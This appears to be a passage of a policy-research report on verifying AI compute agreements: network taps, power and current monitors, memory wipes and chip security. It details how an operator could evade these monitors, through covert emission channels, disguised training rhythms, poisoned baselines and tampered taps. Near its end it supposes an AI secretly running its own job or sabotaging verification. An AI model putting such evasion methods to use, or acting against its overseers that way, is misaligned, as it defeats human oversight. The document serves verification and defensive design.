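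Cankaya concludes that such leaks pose a negligible risk if the building has basic defences, which seems a little too confident. MIRI cites a 2020 experiment called BitJabber, which used ordinary memory chips to send 300,000 bits a second at very close range and 100,000 through a 15-centimetre concrete wall. Most of these experiments also assume a thief who has infected one computer, whereas a data-centre operator owns thousands of servers and can put receivers wherever it likes. If 1,000 servers could each leak 1,000 bits a second without interfering with one another, together they would leak a megabit a second.

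The simplest way around the sensor is to have someone carry the data out. Carrying out one two-terabyte drive every three months moves as much data as a continuous hidden two-megabit-per-second channel. Scher and Thiergart note that a verifier may easily confirm that a building is secure enough to stop people stealing chips, but that protecting model weights takes much higher security.

The table shows how long each path would take to carry the compressed trillion-parameter model.

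| Path | Rate | Time to send the model |
|---|---|---|
| Heat, within 40 centimetres | 8 bits an hour | 57 million years |
| Fan noise, within 8 metres | 900 bits an hour | 500,000 years |
| Power line, measured at the floor's electrical panel | 10 bits a second | 13,000 years |
| Radio from memory chips, at 3 metres | 1,000 bits a second | 130 years |
| Radio from memory chips, through a concrete wall (BitJabber) | 100,000 bits a second | 15 months |
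| Hidden ultrasonic transducers, across 6 metres of air | 180,000 bits a second | 8 months |
| Hidden ultrasonic transducers, through steel | 17 megabits a second | 64 hours |
| Hidden optical fibre | 400 gigabits a second | 10 seconds |

Answering outsiders' questions with a secret model inside the building requires a steady flow of data. Cankaya estimates that sending out even 0.01% of the output of a 100,000-accelerator cluster would take 160 to 320 kilobits a second. BitJabber's best rate is within that range, but the leak he cites is at least 160 times too slow.

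Secretly joining pods into one training run takes much more bandwidth. In the low-communication run described earlier, each rack has to send a 500-gigabyte update in about an hour, or roughly a gigabit a second. No accidental emission described in these sources carries data nearly that fast, so the operator would need hidden cables or purpose-built transmitters, which inspectors can look for.

### Closing the other exits

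MIRI studied whether a verifier could close these paths in existing data centres at a reasonable cost, and published its findings in May 2026 after three weeks of research. It assumed the operator is a state that cheats only where it is unlikely to get caught, but can hide hardware inside servers where a trained inspector would probably miss it. MIRI tolerates leaks of a few kilobits a second, because at 5 kilobits a second even a 70-billion-parameter model, stored at one byte per parameter, would take three and a half years to send.

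The study relies on a basic result in information theory, the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the most data that any noisy channel can carry:

C = B × log₂(1 + S/N)

C is the capacity in bits per second, B is the width of the available frequency range in hertz, S is the power of the signal and N is the power of the noise. Heat is a slow channel because B is tiny. A radio channel can be a billion hertz wide, so the verifier has to reduce S/N instead. The noise has to be about 1.4 million times stronger than the signal to hold such a channel to 1,000 bits per second.

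Metal walls weaken the operator's wireless signal, and a jammer adds noise. The verifier would also install sensors to detect unexplained signals, so the operator would have to keep the signal weak to avoid detection. Jamming would normally prevent these sensors from detecting signals too. MIRI suggests either giving the sensors the jammer's exact noise pattern so they can subtract it, or pausing the jammer at times the operator can't predict.

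In MIRI's example design, a sheet-metal enclosure surrounds each group of eight racks. Cables, air and water enter through ducts with at least two right-angle bends, which block most radio waves and sound. Metal also separates the racks from one another.

Power cables are harder to secure. Filters can remove high frequencies, but they have to let the mains current through, and commercial ones usually pass some higher frequencies as well. If a signal is as strong as the noise and has 10,000 hertz of bandwidth, each cable can carry up to 10,000 bits a second. The 64 cables in a group of eight racks could then carry up to 640,000 bits a second in total. MIRI therefore wants jammers on the cables too, and expects them to cut the capacity to tens of bits a second per cable.

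Some of the other defences are simple. Air gaps and soft mountings stop vibrations from passing between racks. Cooling water falls through the air inside a transparent tank, which interrupts any sound travelling along the water and exposes any cable hidden in the pipe. A plate of tempered glass under each rack shatters if someone drills up from a tunnel. On the declared fibres, the verifier's equipment converts the light to an electrical signal and back, as the Secure Gateway Device does.

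MIRI estimates that the parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 per group of eight racks, or about 0.1–0.5% of the racks' $32 million cost. The range is wide because manufacturers mostly build the power filters by hand to order, and mass production might make them much cheaper. A pod used for training has many more fibres than one used for inference, so converting the light on all of them could add a few per cent to the cost of the servers. Guards and inspections would cost extra. If time were short, MIRI would start with radio leaks and power cables, because an operator can exploit those without hiding any hardware.

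The design still depends on inspectors finding hidden transmitters. MIRI suggests X-raying components and completely dismantling a random sample of racks, perhaps ten at a time, which could destroy $40 million of equipment. How well this works depends on how many racks the operator has altered. A data centre with 100,000 accelerators has about 1,400 racks of 72. If the operator put transmitters in all 556 racks used for a secret training run, dismantling ten racks at random would find at least one 99% of the time. But if the operator needed to alter only one rack to send out a short report, the chance would be 0.7%. Both figures hold only if inspectors always recognise a transmitter when they see one, and MIRI isn't sure whether a full teardown favours the inspector or the side hiding the device.

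Hidden cables and rooms are easier to look for before the building is finished. Baker and colleagues point out that the International Atomic Energy Agency checks the design of nuclear facilities, partly by visiting during construction, to make sure they contain no hidden rooms or pipes. For an existing data centre, the verifier would have to rely more on enclosures around the racks.

Nobody has yet built MIRI's design or tried to defeat it. Its list of channels is meant to be complete, but MIRI calls this a strong claim and asks readers to look for gaps. Physics limits what each known channel can carry, but the verifier can't use those limits to detect whether somebody has propped open an enclosure door.

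### Tampering with the tap

Even if every path has a tap, an operator might try to forge its reports, suppress or delay real ones, or replace the tap with a lookalike. Digital signatures prevent simple forgery. If the tap also numbers its reports, a missing one leaves an obvious gap in the sequence.

When the electronics behind a passive splitter fail, traffic keeps flowing but nobody records it, so an operator that can cause failures can choose when to work unobserved. The parties therefore have to agree in advance on what happens during a gap in recording. Requiring the operator to shut down the link until the tap works again would remove most of the benefit of causing a failure, but it would also punish honest operators for unreliable taps.

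A signature proves which device made a report, but it doesn't prove that the device received the real traffic. An operator with access to the splitter might disconnect the tap and feed it imitation chatbot traffic. The tap would then sign correct hashes of the wrong data. The verifier therefore has to protect the fibre and the splitter as well as the electronics.

The tap's secret signing key is also at risk, since the tap may spend years in the operator's building. A hardware security expert told Baker and colleagues that researchers had broken every dedicated security module they had obtained. So the verifier can't rely on a secure chip alone, and also needs a case that shows if it has been opened, regular inspections, and a way to cancel a stolen key.

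MIRI describes a seal in which the manufacturer embeds a device's electronics in clear resin full of reflective particles, and the verifier records the particles' positions. The random arrangement would be very difficult to copy, so an inspector could tell whether somebody has opened or swapped the device. Baker and colleagues suggest adding tamper-evident cameras, like those the International Atomic Energy Agency uses, which inspectors would check on site.

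Seals don't help if the device was compromised before it left the factory. Cankaya and colleagues cite a 2026 survey that found no single way of checking a chip is enough against a highly capable attacker. Such an attacker might corrupt a circuit design that the chip maker buys from another company, or put different silicon into the finished package, and a software update can't fix either problem.

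Inspectors can strip a chip layer by layer and examine each layer with an electron microscope. Modern chips have up to 100 layers, so Baker and colleagues suggest working on many copies at once, each stripped to a different depth. This destroys the chips, so inspectors can only examine a sample and infer that the installed ones are the same. A secret change to a chip's design may also be hard to hide at the factory. Someone with experience in chip manufacturing told Baker and colleagues that many people in a company would normally know about a change to an existing design, because it requires several approvals.

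Taps are easier to check than most computers because they do so little. Cankaya thinks a basic tap may be simple enough for formal verification, a mathematical proof that a design does what its specification requires. Linux, by comparison, has millions of lines of code, and researchers have found more than 1,000 security flaws in it in recent years. An active warden is more complicated, and Cankaya leaves open whether engineers could verify one that also handles encryption and web traffic.

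Building the tap on an FPGA also makes sabotage harder, because the factory doesn't know which circuits the buyer will later configure on the chip. The German company Infodas sells a network card that uses this approach. Technicians configure its FPGA in a secure facility after manufacture, and the card is approved for German, EU and NATO information classified up to secret.

Another defence is to put two taps one after the other on the same cable, from rival suppliers that are unlikely to work together, and check that their hashes match. The operator would then have to corrupt both in the same way. However, each splitter weakens the light. The link in the earlier example had 1.56 decibels to spare and each splitter used 0.76, so a second splitter would leave almost no margin. The two taps could share the light from one splitter, but each would need a more sensitive detector, and an operator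 that fed false traffic into their shared fibre would fool both.

### What a tap could do to the operator

The operator has similar reasons to distrust the tap. Cankaya considers a verifier that wants to steal secrets, corrupt a training run or damage the cluster. Such a verifier might build a hidden function into every tap, or hide a few modified taps in a shipment of genuine ones.

The operator can recompute every hash the tap sends and remove any signal from the timing, as with the Secure Gateway Device. The tap could still encode a message in the order of correct hashes, so Cankaya suggests keeping them in the same order as the original traffic.

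A verifier might also learn secrets from an honest tap by hashing guesses and comparing them with the tap's hashes. Grouping packets prevents this for conversations, but it may not be enough on storage links, where the operator sometimes loads long files that the verifier also has. If the tap hashes a public dataset in predictable blocks, the verifier can hash its own copy and find out what the operator is training on. Mixing a secret random number into each hash would probably solve this, as long as the operator reveals the number in an audit and the tap can't pass it to the verifier earlier.

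Sabotage is mainly a risk with active taps. Splitters on both sides of the tap would reveal altered messages, but they wouldn't help much if a rival state used its taps to shut down a country's AI services during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest keeping monitoring devices off the internet, partly to prevent the verifier from sending a command to many of them at once.

This safeguard protects an active tap less well, because customers' traffic passes through the tap. The verifier could pose as a customer and send a prompt containing a secret trigger. The operator would therefore want a quick way to replace a tap that stops working. A bypass switch would be cheap, but the operator could then avoid monitoring by claiming a fault. A spare tap from another supplier would be safer for both sides.

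An operator can demand safeguards before accepting any taps. Baker and colleagues propose that all parties use the same simple, open design, so a state that planted a flaw in it would also expose its own data centres. The operator could watch the taps being made, scan them and dismantle a random sample. Cankaya also proposes monitoring the taps and the vehicles carrying them all the way to the data centre. As with the racks, sampling works poorly when only a few devices are bad. If two taps out of 1,000 contain a hidden function, dismantling 100 would find at least one of them only 19% of the time, so the operator would also need to scan the rest.

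Inspectors themselves are a risk. In nuclear arms control, representatives of the host country accompany inspectors throughout their visits, and Baker and colleagues recommend the same for data centres. Dismantling racks is also a problem because their memory and drives may contain model weights or customers' data. An operator would want to erase these before inspectors took anything away, but the verifier might suspect it of erasing evidence.

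MIRI's defences could also be used for spying. A sensor that can detect a hidden transmitter may also pick up accidental signals from the operator's computers. MIRI mentions that researchers in 2013 worked out encryption keys from the sounds a computer made. An operator should therefore insist on limiting and checking what these sensors send out, just as it would for a network tap.

The two sides may still disagree about how much to disclose. MIRI wants to keep the sensors' exact sensitivity secret, so that a cheater doesn't know how quiet it has to be to avoid detection. But an operator can't fully vet a device without knowing what it can do. Baker and colleagues suggest letting everyone examine some parts of the system and keeping others confidential. For sensors, the parties could disclose everything about the output and keep only the sensitivity secret. The operator could then check that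 nothing forbidden was leaving the building, but it would have to accept a sensor of unknown sensitivity beside its most valuable computers.

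## Checking network records against power and other measurements

An operator that has fooled every network tap, or laid a cable around them, still needs accelerators for its secret training, which occupies them for months, draws electricity and fills memory. To detect this through compute accounting, the verifier adds up the declared work that replay confirmed, then compares the total with what the chips could have done in that time, or with an estimate of what they did. Scher and Thiergart describe the aim as showing that too little computing is left over for a violation.

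An operator might declare that 100,000 accelerators are running a chatbot while secretly training a model on 40,000 of them. Over 90 days, the accelerators provide 216 million accelerator-hours, and the chatbot's answers account for about 130 million. The operator has to explain the other 86 million, even if its network traffic looked consistent with a chatbot. It could say that the chips were idle, which a power meter would contradict, or overstate how much computation the chatbot needed.

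### Adding up the work

Baker and colleagues set out three ways to do the sum. The simplest is to count the hours that accelerators were active and assume that the operator ran its declared jobs efficiently:

hours accounted for = declared operations / (peak operations per hour × share of peak achieved)

The verifier has to estimate the share of peak performance on the high side, because an operator that runs more efficiently than expected will have hours left over. At 40% of peak, the trillion-parameter run described earlier takes 83 million hours on H100s. If the operator reaches 50% without disclosing it, the run takes 67 million hours and leaves nearly 17 million to spare. A high estimate also means that some of an honest operator's hours will look unexplained if its code is slow. Baker and colleagues suggest that the verifier could help the operator improve the code.

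Inspectors can also estimate the number of operations from electricity use. But training programs often repeat calculations to save memory, so the chips perform more operations than the job strictly needs. In Scher and Thiergart's example, an operator declares 10²⁵ operations while its chips perform 1.5 × 10²⁵. The extra operations could be legitimate repetition or a secret job, so the rules would have to limit how much repetition the operator can claim.

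The verifier could also predict each declared job's physical signature, such as its power use over time, and count only the hours when measurements match the prediction. An operator might get around this by fitting a job into fewer hours while keeping its signature. Baker and colleagues want researchers to find out whether that works.

All three methods depend on knowing the declared work. Besides padding its code, an operator could falsely claim that it served the chatbot's customers in small, wasteful batches, which take more chip time per answer. Cankaya notes that exact replay could expose the false claim because it works only with the true batch size. *Bit-Exact AI Inference Verification Without Performance Tradeoffs* (2026) reports predicting the exact outputs of four types of NVIDIA accelerator, so such a check may be practical on mixed hardware.

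### How much hidden work a power meter can rule out

Every operation uses energy, but the amount varies widely. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) reports measurements between 0.79 and 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation on an NVIDIA A100. Most of the difference came from the number format. The values being multiplied also mattered, and multiplying zeros used the least energy.

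An operator can therefore run its declared work cheaply and spend the energy it saves on secret work. The total stays within what an honest run might have used. The most it can hide is

hidden operations = [(r₁ − r₀) × declared operations + u] / s

Here r₁ and r₀ are the highest and lowest energy per declared operation, s is the lowest energy per hidden operation, and u is the verifier's uncertainty about the energy the chip uses when it isn't calculating. The hidden work also has to fit into the time the declared work leaves free.

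Suppose the verifier has confirmed that the declared work used 16-bit numbers, which cost 1.10 to 2.19 picojoules per operation. Hidden 8-bit operations cost as little as 0.51. The worst case comes when the declared work takes up 42% of the chip's capacity. As a share of that capacity, the hidden work could then reach

0.42 × (2.19 − 1.10) / 0.51 + 0.26 ≈ 1.16

where 0.26 is the allowance for u. The answer can exceed 1 because the chip runs 8-bit operations twice as fast as the 16-bit ones used to measure its capacity. This is a ceiling, and no real program may reach it. In a practical test, Kimpson and colleagues matched the energy use of honest and cheating runs, and hid work equal to 41% of capacity.

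Further checks and assumptions lower the ceiling. Each row of the table keeps those above it.

| What the verifier knows or assumes | Most work that could be hidden, as a share of capacity |
|---|---|
| The number format of the declared work | 116% |
| The energy the declared work should use, from running it again | 34% |
| Hidden work costs at least as much energy as the AI calculations tested | 7.1% |
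| The chip was in use throughout, so it never drew as little power as a cold one | 5.9% |

Rerunning the work helps only if the verifier also knows the chip's clock speed, which changes the energy per operation. No method of checking the clock is ready for use, and without one the ceiling stays near 100%. However, in the first two rows, the hidden operations that use the least energy are multiplications by zero, which are useless to a cheat.

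Kimpson and colleagues took these measurements from the chips' own energy counters and haven't extended the calculation to a whole data centre. If the 5.9% figure held for 100,000 H100s, the operator could still hide enough operations to complete the trillion-parameter run in about eight months. Total electricity use is therefore a weak check on its own.

### Following the rhythm of training steps

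The pattern of power use over time is more informative. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson and colleagues simulated a data centre where one large job, either training or inference, took 90% of the peak power and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the rest. When the large job was training, power fell by about 30% whenever the accelerators stopped calculating to exchange gradients, roughly once a second. When it was inference, power fluctuated just as strongly, but not at regular intervals.

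A real run's pace drifts as chips overheat or links become congested, so a test for one fixed frequency soon loses it. The researchers borrowed a method from sonar. Their tracker cuts five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames and measures how far each of 23 frequencies stands out in each frame. It then looks for the path through the frames with the best score:

score = (total contrast along the path − total change in frequency) / number of frames

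A strong beat that drifts slowly gets a high score. Noise gets a low score because a path has to jump around to follow its peaks, and each jump lowers the score.

The tracker detected at least 96% of training runs when the operator made no attempt to hide them, with false alarms in 1% of inference traces. The fixed-frequency test detected 98% when the pace was steady but only 23% when it drifted moderately. The tracker needed at least two readings a second. It detected only about a third of the runs with a meter that averaged over a full second.

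Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways to disguise training. Five hid nothing at any setting: shifting the boundaries between steps, choosing an unusual pace, smoothing the changes in power, filling the quiet phases with activity, and mixing training with other jobs until training used only a fifth of the power. Letting the pace drift hid at most 3% of five-minute windows. Random pauses hid up to 24%, but made training take about 2.6 times as long.

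The only disguise that worked well was varying the amount of work in each step. One version hid 55% of windows and required 267% extra computation, while another hid 73% and required 93%. The researchers measured the extra computation on a 30-million-parameter model.

A training run lasts far longer than five minutes, so the researchers also combined the evidence over a day, with a false-alarm rate of about 0.1% per run. Within six hours, they caught every run that used the weaker disguise. Of 200 runs that used the better disguise, they caught 44% within an hour and 87% within a day. For nearly all of the remaining 26, the evidence wasn't growing, so watching for longer probably wouldn't have helped.

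The 87% detection rate is also an average over randomly chosen paces, and the disguise worked best between about 0.9 and 1.3 steps a second. Roughly 80 of the 200 runs would have fallen in that range. If all 26 runs that escaped detection were among them, an operator that deliberately chose a pace in that range would escape detection about a third of the time.

Some of this should also apply to network sensors. The links between copies of a model are busiest when power drops, so a verifier could run the same tracker on byte counts and accumulate weak evidence over a day. Uneven steps also require the same extra computation whichever sensor the operator wants to fool.

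The detection rates don't carry over to network traffic, because they come from simulated power data, and the researchers had to invent the inference part of the simulation without measurements to check it against. An operator could flatten its power use by putting a large battery between the accelerators and the meter, though a second meter on the battery would pick up the rhythm of training. Flattening its traffic takes only dummy data and spare bandwidth. Low-communication training removes most of the gradient bursts between pods, but each pod still trains in steps and should have a rhythm in its power use. A meter for the whole building might miss this rhythm if the pods were out of step, so the verifier would want meters on individual pods.

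The tracker can also raise an alarm when nobody is training. Kimpson and colleagues warn that servers working through large batches of prompts, or a chip's own power controls, may produce a rhythm similar to that of training.

### Comparing a chip with its own recordings

A probe on a single accelerator records far more detail than a meter for the whole building. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* trained a classifier on labelled examples from such a probe and reached 97% accuracy on model families that were not in the training data. Detection fell to between 48% and 88% when the operator mixed a LoRA fine-tuning job with other work. A second test, which looked for individual updates, raised detection to at least 98%.

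*Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) instead tried Scher and Thiergart's baseline method, using a detector that flags anything unlike the declared work.

Kimpson clamped a probe to the supply cable of one NVIDIA H200 and recorded 23.4 hours of current. The declared work was reading prompts, generating answers and sitting idle, all with a model of only 168 million parameters. In the threat model, the operator can run any software but can't touch the probe, and the verifier already has recordings of the declared work. The detector learns what is normal from one set of recordings. A separate set is used to fix the alarm threshold, at a score that only 5% of that set's five-second windows exceed.

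The detector flagged at least 99.9% of windows that contained disguised training. The disguises included running training beside inference, alternating between the two, making the steps irregular and lowering the chip's power limit. Kimpson also hid 188 short bursts of training, some only five seconds long, among periods of inference. The monitor caught them all, typically within three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

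One false alarm in 8.8 hours would still be far too many for a large data centre, because probes on each of 100,000 accelerators would produce about 11,000 false alarms an hour. The true rate is also uncertain, since less than half an hour of that test was inference and the rest was idle time. An alarm shows only that the chip did something undeclared, which might be an unlisted maintenance program. Kimpson also didn't test the LoRA disguise that had caused problems earlier, or an operator that adapts its disguise to the detector.

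The recordings are the main weakness. Kimpson left some declared work out of them, as a careless inspector might. When both sets contained only answer generation, the monitor was in alarm 99.97% of the time the chip was idle. That makes the monitor useless, but the verifier would notice the failure.

Leaving idle time out of the first set but including it in the second was a less obvious and more dangerous mistake. The detector treated idle time as unusual, so the threshold rose and the monitor missed all 188 bursts of training. Because it also raised no alarms on declared work, it would have appeared to be working perfectly.

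An operator could cause the same kind of failure on purpose by training during the recording session. Adding 18 windows (90 seconds) of training to the 340 windows that set the threshold completely hid one form of side-by-side training. The monitor still flagged more than 99% of undisguised training, so it would have passed a simple test of whether it worked. Kimpson recommends that verifiers watch the recording sessions, spread them over several days, and test the monitor with training that closely resembles declared work.

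The same advice applies to a baseline of network traffic. If an operator can slip a few gradient exchanges into the approved recording, the verifier's software may learn to accept them.

### Leaving no room in memory

A secret job also needs somewhere to keep its data. The 16 terabytes needed to train the trillion-parameter model have to stay in memory or go to storage between steps. A verifier could check a machine's memory by requesting random pieces of the data it is supposed to hold. The reply has to arrive quickly because, according to Cankaya, reading a server's own memory takes about 100 nanoseconds, while fetching the data from another server takes one or two microseconds. Nobody has yet shown that a probe on the network can measure that difference reliably.

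A stronger method is to wipe the machine's memory. The verifier has the operator fill it with random-looking numbers, then asks for the contents of random locations. If the machine answers correctly and on time, it can't have kept much else in memory. *Software-Based Memory Erasure with relaxed isolation requirements* (Bursuc, Mauw and colleagues, 2024) proves that this can work even if the machine has outside help, provided its connection to the helper is slow enough.

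Sending enough random numbers to fill a rack would take hours, so the machine generates them from a short seed. Each number is a hash of its position and several earlier numbers:

L(n) = H(n, L(p₁), …, L(pₖ))

A cheat that discarded some numbers to make room would have to redo a long chain of hashes to recover them. In *Memory Wipes*, samdorey reports that engineers at Amodo Design used a processor that could compute about 40,900 hashes in the millisecond allowed for a reply. They arranged the numbers so that recovering a missing one would take at least 65,536 hashes.

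They estimate that wiping one tray of a modern NVIDIA rack would take 43 minutes, or more than a day including its disks. Wiping the tray once a week would take up 0.4% of its time without the disks and at least a seventh with them. All the connected machines have to be wiped together, because otherwise the operator could move its data from one to another.

After a wipe, the operator has to reload the secret model, which creates another opportunity to detect it with a tap on the storage links. However, the engineers expect to leave up to a gigabyte per tray unwiped for the operating system and drivers. If an operator could use all of that space, 500 trays could hold the trillion-parameter model, compressed to four bits per parameter. That would be enough space to save the finished model, but not to continue the training.

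### When sensors fail together

Cankaya argues for several layers of detection, since a cheater must get past all of them every time. Baker and colleagues describe network taps and physical sensors as two of six "largely independent" layers. If the two are independent, their miss rates multiply. A tap and a power meter that each miss 20% of secret training runs would together miss only 4% (0.2 × 0.2).

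But the operator chooses a disguise with both sensors in mind. If it runs real customers' requests beside the training, the same dummy workload produces plausible traffic for the tap and a plausible load for the power meter. Suppose the operator manages this in 15% of runs. For each sensor to miss 20% overall, it must miss a fraction q of the others:

0.15 + 0.85 × q = 0.20, so q ≈ 0.059

Both sensors then miss

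0.15 + 0.85 × 0.059² ≈ 15.3%

of runs, nearly four times as many as the simple multiplication suggests. Adding more sensors with the same weakness hardly helps.

| Sensors, each missing 20% | Runs missed if failures are independent | Runs missed if one disguise fools every sensor in 15% of runs |
|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 20% |
| Two | 4% | 15.3% |
| Three | 0.8% | 15.0% |

A less accurate sensor with a different weakness would help more. If the third check were a memory wipe that missed half of all secret runs, regardless of their traffic and power readings, the share missed by all three checks would fall from 15.3% to 7.6%.

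Sensors can also share less obvious weaknesses. The energy calculation and the count of accelerator-hours both assume that the declared work happened, so a false declaration that passes replay makes both wrong. An operator that trains during a single recording session could distort the baselines for both traffic and supply current. As with paired taps, devices from the same supplier could share a flaw.

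A disguise that fools one sensor can still be detected by another. Uneven training steps, for instance, hide the rhythm of training but not the traffic between copies of the model. Low-communication training removes much of that traffic but usually needs more computation, so the operator has more computing hours to explain. If two sensors each missed a fifth of training runs, but no single disguise could fool both, together they would catch every run.

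More sensors also mean more false alarms. With a 1% chance of a false alarm in each five-minute window, each sensor raises about three a day. The verifier could wait until two sensors agree before investigating, but if their failures were independent, it would miss 36% of runs instead of 4%. To choose a rule, the verifier needs to know how often the same disguise fools both sensors. Kimpson's three studies cover only power and current, so finding out would require someone to record network traffic alongside those measurements while a determined attacker tries to fool all the sensors at once.

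## How far off-chip verification can be trusted

Taps, power meters and probes measure an accelerator from outside, so the verifier has to infer what the chip calculated. In on-chip verification, security features inside the accelerator record its work directly. Disguising network traffic doesn't change that record, which also covers training that stays within one rack. But the verifier has to trust a chip that another company designed and the operator owns.

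### Chips that keep their own records

*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposes that an accelerator's firmware, the basic software that controls the chip, automatically save occasional copies of the model weights held in the chip's memory. Weights change at every training step, so these snapshots act as a fingerprint of the run.

The operator would also keep a transcript of each training run, including its data, settings and checkpoints. Inspectors would pick chips at random and read their snapshot hashes, and the operator would match each hash to a declared run. Both sides would then check that repeating the declared training leads to that snapshot. This is a form of proof-of-learning, so forged transcripts are a problem here too.

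Inspectors wouldn't need to examine many chips. If a country had a million accelerators and a secret run used 40,000, a random sample of 74 would include at least one chip from the run 95% of the time. This works only if every chip in the run has saved a snapshot and the inspectors know about all million chips. Shavit therefore wanted governments to track chips from the factory, but acknowledged that companies had already sold hundreds of thousands, many without the necessary security features.

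The scheme also needs firmware that the operator can't secretly replace. Secure boot is meant to ensure this by letting a chip start only with approved system software. The manufacturer normally approves this software, though Baker and colleagues think it may be possible to transfer that power to a verifier. If the chip held a secret key that the operator couldn't read, it could also sign certificates stating which code and data produced a model or an answer.

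Confidential computing could let the verifier run tests on the operator's model without either side seeing the other's secrets. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and OpenMined, an organisation that works on confidential auditing.

*AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) describes a May 2026 meeting where more than 100 researchers and engineers discussed the technology's limits. The technology typically wasn't practical for the largest models, whose weights take up several terabytes. NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin racks may ease that limit, but users still have to trust the manufacturer and how it manages the encryption keys.

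### A long list of broken protections

Baker and colleagues describe the track record of hardware security features as mixed at best. In 2020, a graduate student with a laptop broke an Intel security module that had a high security certification. Researchers have found many flaws in SGX, Intel's confidential-computing technology from 2015, and have bypassed secure boot on products from several companies, including Apple and NVIDIA. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's confidential-computing and hardware root-of-trust technologies. Some products have improved, however. By 2024, publicly known methods of bypassing an iPhone's secure boot worked only on phones with software several years out of date.

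Researchers published three more attacks, Battering RAM, WireTap and TEE.fail, in autumn 2025, and a fourth, StackWarp, in January 2026. The three from 2025 require physical access to a server, which a data-centre operator always has. Cameras and sealed enclosures would make these attacks riskier, but the verifier would then be relying partly on off-chip devices again.

A published attack doesn't prove that an operator could tamper with thousands of chips undetected for months. But a verifier can't easily respond to a newly discovered hardware flaw, because a software update often can't fix it. By Baker and colleagues' figures, replacing four million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

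Manufacturers also have commercial reasons to put speed ahead of security. A separate monitoring device can be slower and simpler, and can come from suppliers the verifier trusts. This is the main argument for off-chip verification, and it seems convincing for rival governments that need a system soon. Baker and colleagues still think on-chip verification could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, and they acknowledge that existing chips may turn out to be secure enough.

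### Why the margin for error shrinks

Off-chip devices give the verifier less information than on-chip ones. Optical taps miss traffic inside copper racks, and power meters can't account for all of the computing work. Researchers have tested parts of the checking procedure, such as replaying a chatbot's answers, but the procedure as a whole is unproven.

Off-chip devices also do not completely remove the need to trust the chip maker. The verifier may want to repeat the operator's work on the same kind of accelerator, which could have a hidden back door. An expert told Baker and colleagues that imitating an AI chip in software takes about 10,000 times as much computing, so it is practical only for very small checks. They suggest converting the operator's code to run on hardware the verifier trusts and comparing the results.

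A small amount of unexplained computing may be tolerable at first. Suppose a verifier can account for all but 5% of the work at a data centre with 100,000 H100s. The unexplained 5% could complete the earlier trillion-parameter training run in about 23 months. If better methods cut the computation needed for the same capability by two-thirds each year, a hidden run started a year later would take under eight months, and one started the year after that would take about 11 weeks.

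To keep the length of the secret run at 23 months, the verifier would have to reduce the unexplained share from 5% to 1.7% after one year and 0.6% after two. If the data centre also doubled its computing power each year, the share would have to fall to 0.8% and then 0.14%. Power meters have the same problem because chips do more work per watt each year, by a factor of about 1.6 according to Scher and Thiergart.

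For this reason, Baker and colleagues expect off-chip verification to suit the early years of an agreement, when some unexplained computing is acceptable. It could stay useful longer if society became better protected, so that causing harm took more computing. Otherwise, governments would need more precise methods, perhaps including better chips. An agreement based on taps should include a plan to develop those chips, because they would take years to design and install.

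### Combining machines with people

Baker and colleagues set out six layers of verification. Each, if fully developed, is meant to check an entire agreement on its own, so one layer can catch what another misses.

| Layer | What it could reveal | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features in AI chips | The code and data that the chips used | Flaws in chips that are expensive to replace |
| Network taps | Traffic that doesn't fit the declared work | The best positions require redesigned hardware |
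| Power meters and other physical sensors, with replay | Computing that the declaration doesn't explain | Imprecise measurements |
| Whistleblower programmes | Violations that employees know about | Violators may use a few loyal staff |
| Interviews | Contradictions in employees' accounts | Staff may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | Evidence gathered without the operator's help | Effectiveness is uncertain, and third parties can't easily check the findings |

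The last three layers would be the quickest to set up, and their weaknesses have little to do with network traffic. Even if a disguise gets past a tap and a power meter, the engineer who wrote it can still report it. Laying a hidden cable or replacing a tap also takes people who could report it, so the personnel layers discourage attacks on the sensors. In nuclear verification, the International Atomic Energy Agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence agencies.

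Whistleblowers are more likely to expose a secret project when more people know about it. If each person had an independent 1% chance of reporting it within a year, a project with 100 people would have a 63% chance of exposure, and one with ten would have a 10% chance. Meta's paper on Llama 3 lists 529 contributors. A secret project would probably use fewer people, and Baker and colleagues warn that the number could fall further as AI takes over engineering work. They suggest requiring AI systems that do this work to refuse to help with violations and to report them, though a determined state might remove that behaviour.

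Other researchers disagree more about what to build first. Cankaya would start with taps at the edge of the building, which he thinks provide most of the security at the lowest cost, though a ban on training would require taps inside the building sooner.

Lucid Computing would start with bandwidth caps and random routing, a weaker deterrent that governments could install sooner. A cap might be useful while governments build something stronger, even if better compression reduced how much it slows training, provided they don't mistake it for proof that nobody is training.

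Scher and Thiergart emphasise physical access. In 2024 they estimated that most technical methods needed years of research, but argued that inspections could often replace them. For example, inspectors might read an operator's code if no secure replay system existed. That could make an agreement possible sooner, but the operator would have to reveal more.

### Cheats with very capable AI

All these plans could fail against an operator with much better AI than their designers expected. In 2024, Nevo and colleagues defined the most capable attackers as state operations with roughly the ability of 1,000 people working for years on a budget of up to $1 billion. Scher and Thiergart warn that with AI at the level of human experts, such an operation might have closer to 100,000 AI workers. They think it is probably futile to design a system now that could withstand superintelligent AI.

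Part of their concern is already real. In early 2026, Anthropic withheld its Mythos model from the public after reporting that the model had found thousands of serious vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. Software that analyses a tap's records could contain similar flaws.

The verifier can use AI to find flaws too, and AI may make it easier to prove that a simple device works correctly. Passive splitters have no software to attack. The hardest parts to defend are probably those that are complicated, such as the audit cluster, and those that take years to replace. Scher and Thiergart also worry that an AI working for the verifier could have its own goals and sabotage the system.

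Most verification plans rely on a cheater fearing the consequences of getting caught. A state may fear sanctions, but an AI running a secret job without its operator's knowledge might not, especially if it expected to finish before anyone could respond. A sensor would have to detect such a job in time to stop it.

### Deterrence and reassurance

For a state, the risk of detection may be enough to prevent cheating. If a cheat gains G by escaping detection and loses L if caught, cheating isn't worthwhile when the chance of detection is greater than

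G / (G + L)

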